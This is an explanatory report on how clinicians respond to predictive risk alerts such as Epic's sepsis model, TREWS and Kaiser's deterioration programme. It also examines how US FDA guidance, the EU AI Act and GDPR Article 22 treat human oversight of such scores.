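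A warning about unusual inputs is the remedy with the most direct support. In the fourth apartment experiment, with 800 people, half saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more than the other half did, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. With the warning, people who saw the model's weights no longer differed significantly from people who didn't.

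The researchers knew which apartments were unusual, but a hospital or utility would need software to find such cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are unusual enough to get a wrong score. A detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce about 59 warnings, of which 50 are false. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take only half an hour, but staff who find that most warnings are false may stop reading them.

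People can find faults in a readable model by inspecting it, an advantage that the experiments on individual decisions don't measure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their misleading apartments this way. They saw the model's large weight on bathrooms and worked out that it would overprice a small apartment with three of them, which would have been much harder with a black box. Researchers caught the asthma rule for pneumonia in the same way. A hospital could have an expert look for such faults in advance, then correct the model or write a specific warning, so that busy doctors would not have to discover them while treating patients.

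## What do clinicians do with risk alerts in working hospitals?

In an experiment, a doctor sees a case with the model's advice and has to give an answer, but on a hospital ward the advice may arrive while she is with another patient, and she may never open it. Hospitals have used automated alerts on hundreds of thousands of people to warn of sepsis or that a patient is about to get much worse. Three of these systems show how much an alert's effect depends on who receives it and what that person has to do next.

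### From the model to the bedside

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a sepsis model in 2018 and a new version in 2022. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold.

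A doctor or nurse practitioner who opens an alert from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, sees the tool's analysis of the patient and can record whether she thinks the patient has sepsis now. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, one of the hospitals had previously used a simple rule that triggered a warning whenever a patient met at least two criteria for widespread inflammation and one for a failing organ.

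Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer that runs its own hospitals, keeps its alerts away from ward staff altogether. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe the path an alert takes in northern California:

1. Every hour, a model estimates each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. A risk of 8% or more triggers an alert.
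2. A specially trained nurse, working remotely, reads the patient's chart.
3. She contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who has no regular patients of her own and examines this one.
4. The rapid-response nurse contacts the patient's doctor, who may start emergency treatment, arrange a move to intensive care or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation.
5. The remote nurse keeps following the case and checks that staff complete the steps.

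Kaiser's alerts come early enough that nobody has to respond at once. Depending on the hospital system, the typical correct alert from Epic's current version came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first ordered an antibiotic, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis).

A "response" can mean anything from closing a window on a screen to giving a drug. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. At the five TREWS hospitals, clinicians recorded a judgment for 89% of patients with an alert, 73% of them within three hours. The gap is very large, though the figures are not quite comparable because one counts alerts and the other counts patients. Some useful responses involve no treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation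 of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian study of a system called CHARTwatch, in which nurses used the risk information to decide whom to monitor and how to divide patients among themselves.

### Three deployments and what their studies measured

The best-known study of the first version of Epic's sepsis model is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The table compares its results with the records from TREWS and Kaiser.

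| | Epic at Michigan, 2018–2019 | TREWS, 2018–2020 | Kaiser, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Scores against later sepsis | Patients whose alert staff confirmed quickly, against other patients with sepsis | Hospitals with the programme, against hospitals still waiting for it |
| Share of true cases flagged | 33% | 82% | 49% |
| Alerts per true case | 8.3 patients flagged | 3.9 patients flagged | At most about 12 |
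| Share acted on | Not measured | 89% evaluated, 38% of those confirmed | Actions after an alert could not be traced |
| Deaths | Not measured | 18.7% lower | 16% lower |

The accuracy rows are only roughly comparable. For Epic and TREWS, a true case is a patient who has sepsis at some point in the stay, while for Kaiser it is a deterioration within 12 hours, which is harder to predict. Kaiser's figure of 12 comes from its alert threshold of 8% risk, or about one chance in 12 of deteriorating, and many patients with alerts are at higher risk than that.

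Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis scores on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged 6,971 stays, but these included only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis. In 660 of the 843, the patient received antibiotics on time anyway. In the other 183, or one for every 38 stays flagged, an alert could have given staff information they had not already acted on.

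Epic replied that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low, which would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. This is a weak defense, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but also made the model miss more cases, and it was already missing two thirds of them. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4% fall in deaths from sepsis. The Michigan study can't contradict that result, because only two hospital units received live alerts and the study measured the score's accuracy, not the effects of acting on it.

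The TREWS records tell us more about what clinicians do. Over two years, the system screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591. Researchers later worked out from the records which patients had had sepsis, so we can see how well clinicians sorted true alerts from false ones. The figures in the first row were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not |
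|---|---|---|
| Clinician evaluated the alert | About 7,600 | About 20,600 |
| Clinician confirmed it | 5,388 (71%) | 5,256 (25%) |

Clinicians filtered out many of the false alerts. About 27% of the alerts they evaluated were for patients with sepsis, compared with 51% of the alerts they confirmed. But they also dismissed 29% of the true alerts. Of all sepsis visits, TREWS flagged 82%, and clinicians confirmed an alert in only 55%. Some of those dismissals were probably right at the time, because clinicians were asked whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and the alert could come before the illness was established.

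Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true alert if the patient lacked the usual symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways. Alerts might help most with these patients, since doctors can usually recognize a typical case without software. Dismissals were also more common in the evening and at night.

### Patients whose alerts get a quick answer

The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarizes the main result on TREWS and deaths, which Adams and colleagues published in 2022. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between patients. That is a relative reduction of 18.7%, with a plausible range of 9% to 27%.

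*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this a trial, but nobody chose at random which patients' alerts would be confirmed quickly. Suppose quick confirmation has no effect, and that patients with a straightforward infection die 10% of the time and patients with a complicated illness 25% of the time. If 60% of the quickly confirmed patients are straightforward cases, compared with 40% of the rest, the death rates will be 16% and 19%. That 3-point difference would come entirely from the mix of patients.

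Adams and colleagues could adjust only for recorded differences of this kind. Unrecorded differences are still a concern because clinicians were slower to accept alerts for patients with complicated illnesses.

The timing of antibiotics gives a rough check on the 18.7% figure. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had antibiotics ordered about 1.85 hours sooner than the others. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in deaths. If that is a relative increase, ordering antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner should reduce deaths by about 7%, well short of 18.7%. Earlier fluids and closer attention may account for some of the gap, and differences between the patients may account for the rest. Because the 4% figure is also an association, this check is inconclusive,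 but it suggests that the true benefit is smaller than 18.7%.

Kaiser's study avoids this problem by comparing all patients who reached the alert threshold, whether or not anybody responded. The programme started at 19 hospitals on different dates between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues calculated afterward when patients would have triggered an alert at hospitals that did not have it yet. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients died at hospitals with the programme and 20.4% died at hospitals still without it. After adjustment, the relative risk of death was 0.84, with a plausible range of 0.78 to 0.90.

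The study estimates that the programme prevented 520 deaths a year. That looks a little high, since the study's own rate of 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 patients gives about 460 when applied to 153,000 hospital stays a year.

The death rate fell at all 19 hospitals. It fell especially sharply at several that had used the programme for only about three months, including one where it dropped from 23% to 9%. The patient groups there are small, so the sharp falls may be due to chance. A general decline in deaths would also produce this pattern, because the "before" period at a hospital that started late stretches back to 2015 and the "after" period covers only the final months. The researchers adjusted for such a trend and for differences between patients, which reduced the programme's apparent benefit from 23% to 16%.

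Escobar and colleagues could not find what the programme changed. Patients at hospitals with and without it had similar treatments, measurements of vital signs and changes to their care instructions. If the alerts saved lives, staff must have acted differently, perhaps by doing the same things sooner, which the data could not show. The researchers acknowledge that a broad change in hospital culture could also explain the result.

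Even if the programme did save those lives, the study can't separate the model's effect from the nurses'. Kaiser put rapid-response nurses on duty around the clock, trained the staff and checked that people followed the steps. A hospital could test how much the model contributes by giving the same nurses a list drawn up with a simpler score. If deaths fell as much, most of the benefit would be due to the nurses.

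### Why most alerts are false

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after too many have proved useless. It usually happens because the predicted event is rare, and it can happen even when the score ranks patients well.

MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, had the best result in the 2026 test of Epic's current version, with an AUC of 0.92. About 1.8% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The researchers set the threshold so that the model would catch 60% of them. For 10,000 patients, the results look like this:

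| | Patients | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Develop sepsis | 180 | 108 |
| Don't develop sepsis | 9,820 | About 430 |
| Total | 10,000 | About 540 |

Four out of five flagged patients don't have sepsis. The model flags only 4.4% of patients without sepsis, but they outnumber patients with sepsis 55 to 1. For half of the flagged patients to have sepsis, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.1%, with the model still catching as many cases. The model also misses 72 patients with sepsis, so staff still have to watch the patients it doesn't flag.

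This example counts each patient once. On a ward, patients are scored repeatedly, and most scores fall long before or after the hours in which the patient becomes ill. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff at the four hospital systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. If checking an alert takes five minutes, each case would take roughly two to three hours of work. Over the whole hospital stay, the figure is 4 to 8 alerts per case, which is more manageable but less useful to a nurse deciding whom to see first.

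Hospitals can silence repeat alerts. At one alert every 15 minutes, a patient whose score stays above the threshold for eight hours would set off 32. Allowing only one alert every eight hours would remove 31 of them, but it would not make the remaining alert more likely to be correct.

Ignoring most alerts is understandable, but it removes most of the benefit. Staff at the other health system acknowledged 13% of alerts. If MetroHealth's staff looked at a random 13% of flagged patients, they would reach about 14 of the 180 patients with sepsis, even though the model's AUC would still be 0.92.

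At the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. Yet clinicians who had recently dealt with a TREWS alert were about 22% more likely to evaluate the next one. Familiarity may have helped, or the same willing people may have kept responding. Escobar and colleagues describe a study by Bedoya and colleagues of an automated version of a common early warning score. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, ward nurses largely ignored the score, and neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care changed.

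*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of TREWS's better reception to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it. That may be right, but TREWS also flagged about four patients for each one with sepsis, compared with about eight for Epic's first version, and people may respond more to an alert that is right more often.

### Nurses as a screening step

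Kaiser's arrangement moves the false alerts to people whose job is to read them, though it doesn't make the alerts any more accurate. The model produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 350 patients on its wards would have about ten a day. A doctor interrupted by ten alerts a day for one or two real emergencies might soon stop looking at them. A remote nurse can read ten charts without leaving any other patient waiting, and a doctor who gets a call knows that two nurses have already considered the case.

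The call also makes the alert harder to ignore. A doctor can close a window on a screen without giving a reason, but it is more awkward to ignore a colleague who has just examined the patient and will check again later. This pressure to respond may matter as much as the extra judgment, though Kaiser's study did not separate the two effects.

Each screening step takes time. A 12-hour warning leaves enough, but the sepsis alerts at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta might not, because the typical warning came only 1.4 hours before staff acted. The remote nurse can also be wrong, as the TREWS clinicians were when they dismissed 29% of true alerts. Kaiser spreads the expense of screening over 21 hospitals, which Escobar and colleagues say many hospitals may not be able to do.

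### Randomized trials and current versions

Randomization would remove the doubt about which patients get a quick answer. Escobar and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Kollef and colleagues that randomized whether clinicians saw a patient's deterioration alert. Patients whose alerts were visible left the hospital sooner but were no less likely to die there or to need intensive care. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study and could have missed a modest reduction in deaths, but its result is still a reason to be careful with the 16%.

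A trial in Thailand tested sepsis alerts in one emergency department. According to the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had the alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. The trial gives better evidence that alerts can speed up treatment than the TREWS comparison does, but the gain is modest, and faster treatment is only a step toward fewer deaths. Only three of the review's 11 studies looked at anything beyond how well the model detected sepsis.

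The 2021 criticism of Epic's model is partly out of date. The 2026 study ran both versions of the model on the same patients, covering 227,091 hospital and emergency visits.

| With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The share of alerts that are true has roughly doubled, and the current version often flags patients before their doctors act. Its AUC falls by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers count only scores from before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the current version, but more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the first, so the older findings still describe what some clinicians see.

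Even the newer figures somewhat overstate the share of sepsis cases the model catches. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

The definition of sepsis also makes the alerts hard to evaluate, because a patient counts as a case only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help turn the patient into a recorded case, which makes the alert look correct. Treatment can similarly hide whether an override was right. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, but the old version was already sending alerts and may have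 raised the count earlier. They did not study whether fewer patients died.

Thresholds don't transfer between hospitals either. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients.

### Could staff lose the skill of noticing?

Automation bias affects decisions people make while they can see the advice. A slower risk is that people who work with alerts for years become worse at noticing danger without them. To measure this, researchers have to compare how well the same staff do without alerts before the system arrives and after they have become used to it, because performance with the alerts on can improve even if unaided skill declines.

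Kaiser's model flags only about half of the patients who deteriorate, so ward staff still have to find the others themselves. Escobar and colleagues checked whether patients who never triggered an alert did worse once the programme began, mainly because they worried that attention would shift away from them. These patients did not do worse, with a relative risk of death of 0.97 (plausible range 0.93 to 1.02). This is also mildly reassuring about whether staff kept their skill at recognizing deterioration without an alert. But most of these patients were never in much danger, so the overall death rate might not reveal it if nurses became slower to recognize the few who were. Kaiser's ward staff also never saw the scores, which gave them less opportunity to depend on them.

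A better test of whether staff lose skill could use cases from the first hour, when Epic's model has no usable score for patients who develop sepsis before their blood count is back. Staff have to recognize the illness in these patients on their own. A hospital could record how long these patients wait for antibiotics in the year before the alerts begin and in each year after. If the wait grew while other care stayed the same, that would suggest staff had lost skill. The hospital would have to check for other causes, such as a more crowded emergency department.

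Studies of sepsis alerts should examine newly trained staff separately, as should studies of the Allegheny hotline. A nurse who has worked only on wards with these alerts has had less need to develop her own judgment, and a study that follows only experienced staff could miss this problem.

### What alerts can't tell us about readable models

None of the three systems is a short point score like 2HELPS2B. Epic's first version was a regression, which people could in principle read, but the company kept it proprietary. The current version combines many decision trees and is too complicated to follow. Kaiser's model is also a regression, but its inputs include an illness severity score that runs from 0 to 414, and the doctor at the bedside sees none of it.

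Kaiser's result is therefore evidence that advice can help doctors who can't see the model, at least if trained nurses act as intermediaries. It doesn't show that a readable score would have worked less well, because no hospital in the study used one. TREWS displays its analysis to everyone who opens an alert. The display may partly explain the system's high response rate, but there was no group without it for comparison.

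Between versions, Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the training, which now uses each hospital's own records. The first version was trained partly on billing codes, which hospitals apply differently. Any of these changes could have raised the AUC, so the improvement doesn't prove that complicated models predict sepsis better than simple ones.

The history of that first version does support Rudin's point that people find faults in a model by reading it. One of its inputs was whether the patient had been given antibiotics, which usually means a doctor already suspects an infection. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), suspected that the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*,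 the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but only 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. If these figures are AUCs, as they appear to be, the second is close to what guessing would achieve.

A doctor shown the list of inputs might have noticed the antibiotics in minutes, much as other doctors noticed the asthma rule for pneumonia. But the model was proprietary, so outside researchers had to find the weakness by testing it on tens of thousands of patients, after hundreds of hospitals had installed it. The current version still uses medications as inputs, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so a hospital considering buying it should ask which ones.

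## What do laws and regulators require of the person who decides?

Most of the law on advisory scores applies to the organizations that build or use them. It affects the doctor or planner indirectly, through what those organizations must tell her and let her do. In the US, software whose advice a doctor can check for herself may be exempt from regulation as a medical device. In the EU, by contrast, having a person decide does not by itself exempt a system from the rules on high-risk AI, which require that people be able to oversee it.

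### When software counts as a medical device in the US

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises health care professionals. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, but its four criteria come from the law itself. Software is exempt only if it meets all of them:

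1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as heart-monitor electrodes.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a published guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
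4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The review criterion resembles Rudin's case for readable models but is less demanding. The FDA recommends that the maker identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also flag anything missing or unusual in the patient's data. The FDA applies the same standard to complicated and proprietary software, so a black box could in principle pass if its maker disclosed enough. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more opaque the software is to its users, the more likely the FDA is to classify it as a device.

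One of the FDA's examples suggests how much a software maker has to disclose. The software recommends follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's records and the written report. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases, and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA still considers it a medical device because the doctor can't tell exactly which information it uses, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which facts most influenced the recommendation.

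The review criterion requires that the software be meant to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, but it doesn't require doctors to do so. A maker could satisfy it with documents that few doctors ever open. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation.

### Long-term risks and the next 24 hours

Software that gives a single, specific answer normally fails the third criterion, because the FDA sees it as directing the doctor's judgment. In January 2026 the agency said it now does not intend to enforce the device rules ("enforcement discretion") if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current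 chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed unnecessary conditions.

The new policy covers some risk scores, as the FDA's paired examples show.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | The FDA still regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same function, predicting an event in the next 24 hours |
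| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
| A recommended course of care for chronic low back pain | A recommended course of care for acute back pain after an injury |

The FDA explains in its discussion of the review criterion that a doctor with an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, because she can't properly consider other information. The rule makes sense on this view, since the regulator checks the software when the doctor probably can't.

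But the period a score covers is only a rough guide to how long the doctor has to think. Kaiser's alerts predict deterioration within 12 hours, and two nurses still review each case before calling the doctor. A family doctor may glance at a ten-year heart risk for 20 seconds at the end of an appointment. Under its approach, the FDA could therefore regulate a carefully reviewed score but not one that hardly anybody checks.

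FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that the FDA has not said which prediction periods qualify for the new policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) adds that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Sepsis alerts are a clearer case because the FDA lists software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device, even if it uses only ordinary medical information. That description seems to fit both TREWS and Epic's sepsis model.

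### Trying the seizure score against the criteria

The FDA guidance doesn't mention 2HELPS2B, so the classifications below are inferences from its examples. They depend on what the software does with the score.

| Form of the tool | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor adds up the points in her head | Outside the test | There is no software |
| An app adds up findings the doctor enters and lists several recording lengths, with the risk of missing a seizure for each | Probably not a device | The doctor can check the points and choose among the options |
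| The same app recommends one recording length | Unclear | Other lengths may also be reasonable |
| The same app tells the doctor to start a drug immediately | Probably a device | It gives a specific instruction for an urgent decision |
| Software reads the EEG and calculates the score | A device | It analyzes a signal |

The FDA treats a report in which a professional has described an abnormal heart rhythm as medical information, but it treats software that analyzes the heart recording itself as a device. By analogy, an app that uses a neurologist's finding of discharges on one side of the brain could qualify for the exemption from device regulation. A network that classifies EEG patterns, like the one Barnett and colleagues built, could not, however well it explained its answers.

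An app that recommends only one recording length might not qualify for the FDA's exception, because more than one length can be reasonable for the same patient, depending on how much risk of missing a seizure the doctor accepts. Listing several lengths would be legally safer and more useful to the doctor.

The score predicts seizures over 72 hours, a period between the FDA's two cardiovascular examples. A doctor deciding whether to continue a recording usually has time to check six items. But a tool with a readable score can still be a device if the decision is urgent. For example, one tool applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report to decide whether a suspected stroke patient should get a particular drug. The FDA treats it as a device because the doctor has to decide quickly.

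### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. One of them, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is that providers, the organizations that supply a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

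- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

A nurse overseeing a sepsis alert that catches 60% of cases, for example, would need to know that a patient without an alert may still have sepsis. She would also need the authority to act on her own suspicion.

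Article 14 requires human confirmation of a system's output before anyone acts on it only when the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match, with exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement. For other high-risk systems, the power to intervene may be enough. An arrangement like the Tennessee trial, in which a nurse called patients unless their clinician opted out, could probably satisfy the article if clinicians had a real opportunity to object.

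Whether Article 14 applies depends on what the system is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, describe two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

| | Software regulated as a medical device | Software for running infrastructure |
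|---|---|---|
| When it is high-risk | It is a medical device or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside assessment of that device | It is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Original start date | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| New start date | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

Some health-related software could fall under the earlier date, because the law separately covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for emergency services. Other software may fall outside the AI Act because the Act covers only AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output such as a prediction. An app that only adds up six fixed numbers might not qualify, although a computer learned those numbers from data.

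Keeping a person in charge does not change a system's classification because, as the European Commission explains in the draft guidelines, human involvement can't change the purpose for which the provider intends the system. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but it can't get one just by requiring a human to approve the output.

According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the new rules cover infrastructure systems in use before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private electricity company could therefore keep using an unchanged ranking model indefinitely without complying. It is less clear whether the rules would apply if the company retrained the model every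 year, as the Columbia researchers did with their manhole rankings.

### Is a maintenance ranking a safety component?

The AI Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A ranked list of manholes appears to meet the first part, since its purpose is to help prevent fires and explosions. But the Commission reads the definition narrowly for infrastructure. According to McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical damage. The organization using it must also be a government-designated "critical entity", so the same ranking could be high-risk at one company and not at another.

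The draft guidelines count detecting maintenance needs as a possible safety function if neglecting the maintenance could directly compromise the infrastructure. But the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* mostly exclude predictive maintenance. A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs work is not high-risk, because it doesn't control any safety function and the existing safety systems work without it. The Commission also excludes a tool that predicts road maintenance needs, because the tool is one precaution among several.

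By the same reasoning, a list like Con Edison's would probably not be high-risk in Europe. It only changes the order of inspections, and every manhole is inspected within five years whatever its rank. If a company stopped inspecting the lowest-ranked manholes, a dangerous cable ranked too low could go unexamined permanently. The list would then be much harder to describe as one precaution among several. The classification should therefore depend on what the company does with the list as well as on how the model works.

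The Commission's examples for electricity grids are harder to reconcile. They concern software used alongside operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it does so to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it does so to let a human operator check the anomalies, because it then only "enriches" the operator's decisions.

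The Commission also excludes a system that warns the control room of a likely outage, partly because the operator decides whether to act and a false warning does not itself cause an outage. This reasoning leaves out missed warnings, which can matter if operators have learned to wait for an alert. The Commission also gives weight to human involvement here, although it says elsewhere in the guidelines that human involvement doesn't affect classification. The best way to reconcile these positions is probably to say that a human check doesn't change a system's purpose, but that purpose may be so limited that the system has no direct safety function. The final guidelines would be clearer if they explained this.

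Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, reports that the Commission is monitoring proposals to expand the category to include systems that are integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure. Maintenance rankings would be more likely to fall within that wider category.

### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only in certain circumstances, such as with the person's consent. Having an employee make the final decision does not necessarily avoid the restriction, because whether it applies depends on how much people rely on the score in practice.

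The Court of Justice made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to meet future payments, and lenders use the scores to decide on loans. According to National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because any harm to an applicant came from the lender's independent choice. The Court held instead that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

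According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German court's description that a low score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan. If only the bank's final step had counted as the decision, the agency that largely determined the result could have avoided Article 22. The ruling did not settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption applied.

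The ruling concerned credit, but it could also matter for hospitals. If a company calculates a patient's risk and a hospital almost always follows the score when it offers or refuses a treatment, the patient could argue that the company made the decision, even though a doctor signed the form. The hospital might reply that one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied, or that the doctor did make the decision. Article 22 protects people, so a ranking of manholes doesn't raise this question.

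A better test of whether people rely on a score is whether their decisions change when the score changes and the other facts stay the same. Counting how often they agree with the score is a poor measure, because they might have made the same decisions without it. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 95 from the application alone, the score made little difference, but if they would have refused 50, it determined nearly half the decisions. Allegheny County's software fault made the better test possible, and the results suggest that workers did not rely strongly on the score for the most serious calls.

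### Liability for following or rejecting a score

The FDA guidance and Article 14 don't determine who pays if a patient is harmed. In the US, a malpractice claim generally depends on whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably careful colleague would have given, so following or rejecting a score doesn't decide the claim by itself. A doctor who stops an EEG after an hour because the score is 0 can point to a published schedule that supports her. The schedule would help her much less if she had just seen the patient's arm twitching and left it out of the score.

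A doctor who rejects a score may find her decision harder to defend, even if it was reasonable, because the hospital's records will contain the warning but may not include her reason for rejecting it. If she expects a court to hold this against her, she has an incentive to follow scores she has good reason to doubt. Writing down the information outside the score that led her to override it would protect her and help the hospital learn whether its doctors' overrides are any good.

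The FDA's review criterion could make the doctor's position worse. Software is exempt partly because its maker intends the doctor to rely on her own judgment. If the software's advice is wrong, the maker can readily argue that the final responsibility was hers. That argument is fair only if she had the time and information to reach a different conclusion.

### Blame without control

This underlies a serious objection to keeping a human in the loop. An organization can require a person to review the model's output before anyone acts on it, give her little chance to change the result, and blame her when something goes wrong. Suppose a hospital asks a nurse to approve or dismiss 300 alerts during a 12-hour shift. Even with no breaks and no other work, she has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. If she dismisses an alert for a patient who then dies, the record will show her decision but probably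 not the other 299 alerts.

Article 14 only partly answers this objection. Requiring people to stay aware of automation bias doesn't enable them to resist it, and even very experienced radiologists in the mammography study couldn't. A provider could warn about automation bias in the manual without making the nurse's task any easier.

The best reply is that Article 14 requires more than a warning and a person to read it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures proportionate to the risk. The nurse's 2.4 minutes would then be evidence of inadequate oversight, for which the provider and the hospital would have to answer. The SCHUFA ruling also supports this reply, because it stopped a company from avoiding Article 22 by pointing to the person who used its score. But neither rule guarantees that an employer or a court will treat the nurse fairly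 after a death.

The reply also depends on whether regulators check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses methods that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that the software has an override button and that staff have had training, but a system could pass it even if staff override the advice badly. A regulator could test for this in an experiment by giving staff past cases, some with wrong advice, and checking whether their overrides corrected more errors than they created.

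People who do have control should answer for how they use it. Flint's mayor had the authority to set aside the pipe model's ranking, and residents could reasonably hold her responsible for the result. The nurse with 300 alerts has the same formal power to reject a model's advice but little practical ability to use that power well. To tell such cases apart afterward, an investigator would need to know what the person saw, how long they had and whether they could have chosen differently, so the organization has to record this along with the decision.
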